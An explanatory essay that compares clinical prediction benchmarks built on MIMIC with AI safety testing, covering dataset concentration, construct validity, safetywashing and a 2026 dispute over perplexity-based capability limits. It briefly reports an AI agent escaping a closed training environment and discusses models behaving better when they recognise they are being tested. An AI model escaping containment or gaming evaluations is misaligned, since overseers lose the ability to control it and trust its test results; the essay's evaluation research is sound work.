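| The model predicts well | Ranking and calibration on later Boston patients | The same results at the hospital that will use it, for each major group of patients |
| Acting on it helps patients | A reason to run a trial | A randomised trial that compares deaths and complications with and without the model |
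| It does no unacceptable harm | Examples of dangerous advice and of patients for whom it fails | A list of harms and limits set in advance, enough patients to detect them, and monitoring after the trial |

A trial of whether a model helps patients would need about 2,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 17%. That is nearly 40 times as many per group as in Dascena's trial. A model that only warns staff could reasonably go into such a trial once it had worked in silent mode at the hospitals taking part. One that recommends drug doses should also pass a check like that of Festor and colleagues first, and doctors should be free to overrule it.

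To be reasonably sure that a serious error affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, a hospital would have to follow about 3,000 patients without seeing such an error. Most hospitals would have to pool their reports to reach that number in a useful time, and they could do so only if they all ran the same version of the model. After a company retrains the model or a hospital changes its record system, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies, and the hospital should at least repeat the silent test.

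## Does AI safety testing have the same weakness?

Developers of general AI systems, such as chatbots, also use stored cases to judge safety, but the cases are questions and instructions instead of patient records. One test might check whether a model refuses to help with a crime, and another whether it relies on a stereotype when a question doesn't give enough information. If most developers depended on the same few sets of cases, a good score might not predict how a system behaves in use, just as a good MIMIC score doesn't always predict performance in another hospital.

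### How concentrated the tests are

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, catalogued 144 open text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. To find out which ones developers use, they read the release reports of the top 50 models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. Those models came from 29 releases.

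| What developers reported at release | Releases, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Any numerical safety result | 16 |
| A result on at least one open dataset | 13 |
| A result on undisclosed private data | 11 |
| No safety result | 13 |

Only 14 open datasets appeared in any of the reports, and six appeared just once. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions, appeared in eight reports. BBQ, a test of social bias, appeared in six, and no other dataset appeared in more than three.

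TruthfulQA featured in half of the 16 releases with any safety results, not far below MIMIC's 60% share of prediction studies in intensive care. But developers who reported open datasets used nearly three on average, whereas most studies of open intensive care data use a single database. The Gini coefficient is about 0.4 for the 14 datasets that developers reported, compared with 0.60 for the median machine-learning task that Koch and colleagues studied and about 0.85 for the three free intensive care databases that had any users in the count by Kallout and colleagues. Developers didn't settle on one safety test, but they ignored nearly all those available, and including the 130 datasets that none of them reported raises the coefficient for safety tests to about 0.95.

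Secrecy is a bigger problem in AI safety testing than in research on MIMIC. Of the 16 releases with safety results, 11 included results on private data that outsiders can't examine, and three of those (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) reported no other safety results. Anyone with access to MIMIC can check a MIMIC study for mistakes.

These figures are more than two years old, and no comparable count of 2026 releases seems to exist. The five most popular datasets, all from 2020 to 2022, test only what a model writes, but current systems also run programs and use websites. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. A perfect score on all five datasets would not have been evidence that the agent couldn't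 escape.

### Where the test cases come from

Safety datasets come from more varied sources than MIMIC, but the range is still narrow. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues found, 113 are only in English and one is only in Hindi. Sixteen of the 20 organisations that contributed to the most datasets are American. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may not refuse them in another language, and most of these tests would not detect that failure.

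Very few of the safety datasets contain what ordinary users typed. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. MIMIC is better in this respect because its patients are real and each condition is as common in the data as it was at the hospital. Researchers can therefore use MIMIC to estimate how often a model will be wrong in Boston. But a model that fails on 2% of invented requests might fail far more or far less often with real users, depending on what they ask.

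Researchers also increasingly build new safety tests out of old ones. In 2023, 10 of 43 new datasets took some or all of their content from earlier datasets, and in 2024, 34 of 59 did. Röttger and colleagues suggest that this is a sign of a maturing field, and reuse does save work. But tests that share questions also share the questions' faults, so passing both is weaker evidence of a model's safety than it seems. Language models also wrote all the questions in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023, and the model used most often was a version of GPT-3.5. Any type of harmful request that GPT-3.5 rarely produced could be missing from many of these datasets.

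### Do the scores measure safety?

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. The MIMIC-III benchmark's deterioration task has weak construct validity because it uses death as a stand-in for deterioration.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined construct validity in tests of language models. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each benchmark worked.

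| Feature of the benchmark | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or reports uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". About four in ten benchmarks reused existing material, though the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives 42.6% for data from existing benchmarks in one place, and 38.2% for benchmarks and human exams together in another.

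The review covers language models in general, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concern alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as people intend. It also leaves out tests that companies developed but did not publish at a conference. The experts' judgements were only moderately reliable. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, these limitations are unlikely to explain the lack of statistics. A difference of one percentage point between two models on a few hundred questions is often due to luck, as it is when models predict deaths in MIMIC-III.

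Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety scores measure something other than how capable a model is. They compared 26 chat models:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They calculated the weighted sum of those scores that best separated the models (the *first principal component*). This one number captured about 71% of the variation and served as the capability score.
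3. They arranged every safety test so that a higher score meant safer behaviour.
4. For each safety test, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on safety and their ranking on capability.

For *n* models, this rank correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

If five models rank first to fifth on capability, and second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety, the rank correlation is 0.8. Someone who knew only the capability ranking could guess the safety ranking fairly well.

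| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | Social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | Social bias | −0.37 |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get round a model's safeguards | −0.43 |
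| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. TruthfulQA, the most popular test in the release reports, is among those most closely tied to capability. How closely BBQ, the second most popular, tracks capability depends on which part a developer reports. BBQ has ambiguous questions and, for comparison, questions that give enough information to answer. Ren and colleagues found that developers such as Google DeepMind cited results on the comparison questions as evidence of safety, despite that purpose. Many MIMIC users similarly ignored a documented warning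 about diagnosis codes.

They give an example from calibration. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 95% confident, while another answers 60% correctly and is always 60% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. The second model's score is about five times worse only because it answers fewer questions correctly. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

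A test can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. More capable models may be less likely to repeat misconceptions, which is good for users. But the score can't show whether a developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable. The correlations are also rough estimates. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.37 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.02, and models from the same company are not fully independent.

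Later work suggests that the link varies with the models in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The correlation between capability and the paper's measure of misalignment was −0.45 among the first 21 models, but 0.07 among 19 added later. For all 40 it was −0.16, which could easily be due to chance. Models with similar scores on standard knowledge tests differed in safety. The study also shows how a test becomes less useful. Of the 22 models scored on resisting attempts to get round their safeguards, half refused every harmful request in one set, so that set can't distinguish between those 11.

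Different tests of the same kind of safety may also rank models differently. Tests that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls *convergent validity*. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked this for 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same capability label consistently agreed, but correlations between those with the same safety label (refusal, bias or detection of unsafe content) were often close to zero or negative. The study doesn't treat this as proof that the tests are bad, because a word like "bias" can cover several separate behaviours.

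This disagreement makes relying on one test riskier in AI safety testing than in some research on MIMIC. In PhysioNet's sepsis competition, the algorithms ranked in nearly the same order by AUROC in Boston as at the hidden hospital. A developer who picks one refusal test can't assume that another would rank the models in even roughly the same order.

### Differences from MIMIC

Public test questions can end up in a language model's training data by accident, because developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post and discuss the questions. Researchers need approval to access MIMIC, so its test patients normally end up in a prediction model's training data only if a researcher makes a mistake or cheats. Bean and colleagues consider this contamination of language models likely even when developers act in good faith. They cite GSM8K, a popular set of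 school mathematics problems, on which models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new questions of the same kind.

Some developers train on safety datasets deliberately. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes safety training that combined about 1,200 of the developers' own prompts with open datasets. One of these is ToxicChat, a set of 10,166 chat entries that its creators intended for evaluating systems that moderate conversations. Training on it is a sensible way to make a model safer, but if the model later did well on the same entries, that would show little about how it handles new ones.

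New test images hardly changed the ranking of models on ImageNet, but this reassuring result may not apply to language models. Some may have seen more of a test than others during training, so new questions could change their ranking as well as lower their scores.

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Research on MIMIC does not have this problem, because putting patients in a test set later did not change their outcomes, and a sepsis model cannot behave better just for researchers. If a language model can tell tests from ordinary use, even a large and varied test set could give misleading results, and adding more questions of the same kind would not help.

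Safety tests are much easier to make than clinical databases, because researchers can write a set of dangerous requests without a hospital's permission. Researchers published 59 open safety datasets in 2024 alone, while there are still only five free databases for adult intensive care. Developers can also drop a test that is no longer useful, whereas researchers still use the MIMIC-III benchmark nine years after its release. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how developers dropped MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020. The best model scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores, probably because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

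The hardest difference to deal with is the lack of a recorded outcome. Hospitals record whether a patient died, but somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's reply was harmful, and reasonable people disagree about medical advice, political questions and jokes. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used a language model as a judge for at least some answers and 13.0% used human ratings. The judgement can also depend on what the model can do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that the older model could not. It adds that safety depends on users and circumstances as well as on the system. An explanation of how a poison works, for example, could be harmless in a chemistry lesson but dangerous in another conversation.

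### A single yardstick for limiting AI

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about relying on one measure of AI capability. It would not have measured harmful behaviour, but it would have determined when a company had to stop and prove its safeguards.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for the measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare models by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

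perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here each p is the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. If a model gave three words in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the *loss*. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mostly make use of it. If so, perplexity would measure progress in the learning that produces most of that intelligence.

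Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on this in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, they want developers to prove they have enough safeguards before passing each limit, and they describe perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respected it.

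OpenAI's published figures, like MIMIC's data, come from a single source. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured 13 of its models on one fixed dataset drawn from its own code. On that dataset, loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. Outsiders can't rerun the measurement because they don't have the code. Anthropic has published its own curve, but it uses different data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

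Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers and working code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

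| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different capabilities. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored higher.

The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond to a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), explains that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

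Both companies have a commercial interest in which limits the industry adopts, but an outside estimate supports Kaplan's main point. Ivanov studied models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models of equal perplexity, capability rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75% as fast) as it did for the best open models overall. If that also holds for the leading companies' private models, which is uncertain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

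The result hardly changed when Ivanov calculated perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of texts. This suggests that OpenAI would not solve the main problem by replacing its single dataset with a more varied collection of text. Clinical researchers face a similar limit with AUROC, which can't reveal poor calibration however many hospitals they include.

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but add a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, because a trick that improves one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. The measures can also conflict, and then somebody has to decide which one is grounds for stopping a company. Kaplan also proposes that independent auditors work inside the companies to check the figures, which would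 help with any of these measures.

### What AI testers can learn from MIMIC

The strongest argument for shared safety tests, as for MIMIC, is that without them outsiders have to trust each developer's private results. Röttger and colleagues think that more standard, open tests would allow fairer comparisons and encourage developers to build safer models. The nine popular collections of tests they examined used 26 safety datasets, and 17 of those appeared in only one collection. A buyer comparing two models often had no common result to go by. Publishing test questions also lets outsiders find errors like those in MMLU.

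A public test for language models can't safely remain the main test for as long as the MIMIC-III benchmark has. It would be better to combine open questions, which anyone can criticise, with similar hidden ones that an independent body replaces regularly. PhysioNet's competition did something similar when it published data from two hospitals and kept data from a third hidden. Keeping questions hidden would be harder with a chatbot, because a tester who sends them to a company's computers also shows them to the company. The tester would need either a binding promise that the company won't keep the questions or a copy of the model to run elsewhere.

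Other habits carry over more easily. Studies of MIMIC were hard to reproduce because researchers didn't say exactly which patients they had included. For language models, the equivalent details are the model version tested and how it was prompted. *Frontier Lag* (2026), whose audit partly follows the work of Ren and colleagues, proposes standards for reporting both. Ren and colleagues also want researchers to report how each new safety test correlates with capability. This would take little extra work, since capability scores for most models already exist. Developers should report results separately for each language and type of harm, because an average can hide a serious weakness, as it did for some groups of patients at Stanford.

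The case for local testing also applies to language models. A company that puts a language model into a service for teenagers adds its own instructions, tools and users, and the model developer's tests may have included none of them. The company could try the model on real requests without showing users the answers, much as a hospital runs a sepsis model in silent mode. Unlike the hospital, it would have to pay people to judge a sample of the answers. Silent testing would also miss harm that develops over a long conversation, because users can't respond to answers they never see.

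AI safety testers cannot wait for outcomes when measuring the most serious dangers. Sepsis is common enough that a few thousand patients can show whether an alarm saves lives, but nobody can run a trial to find out how often a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Testers have to use substitutes, such as questions about the necessary knowledge or exercises in closed environments, and they may never learn how closely the results match the real risk.
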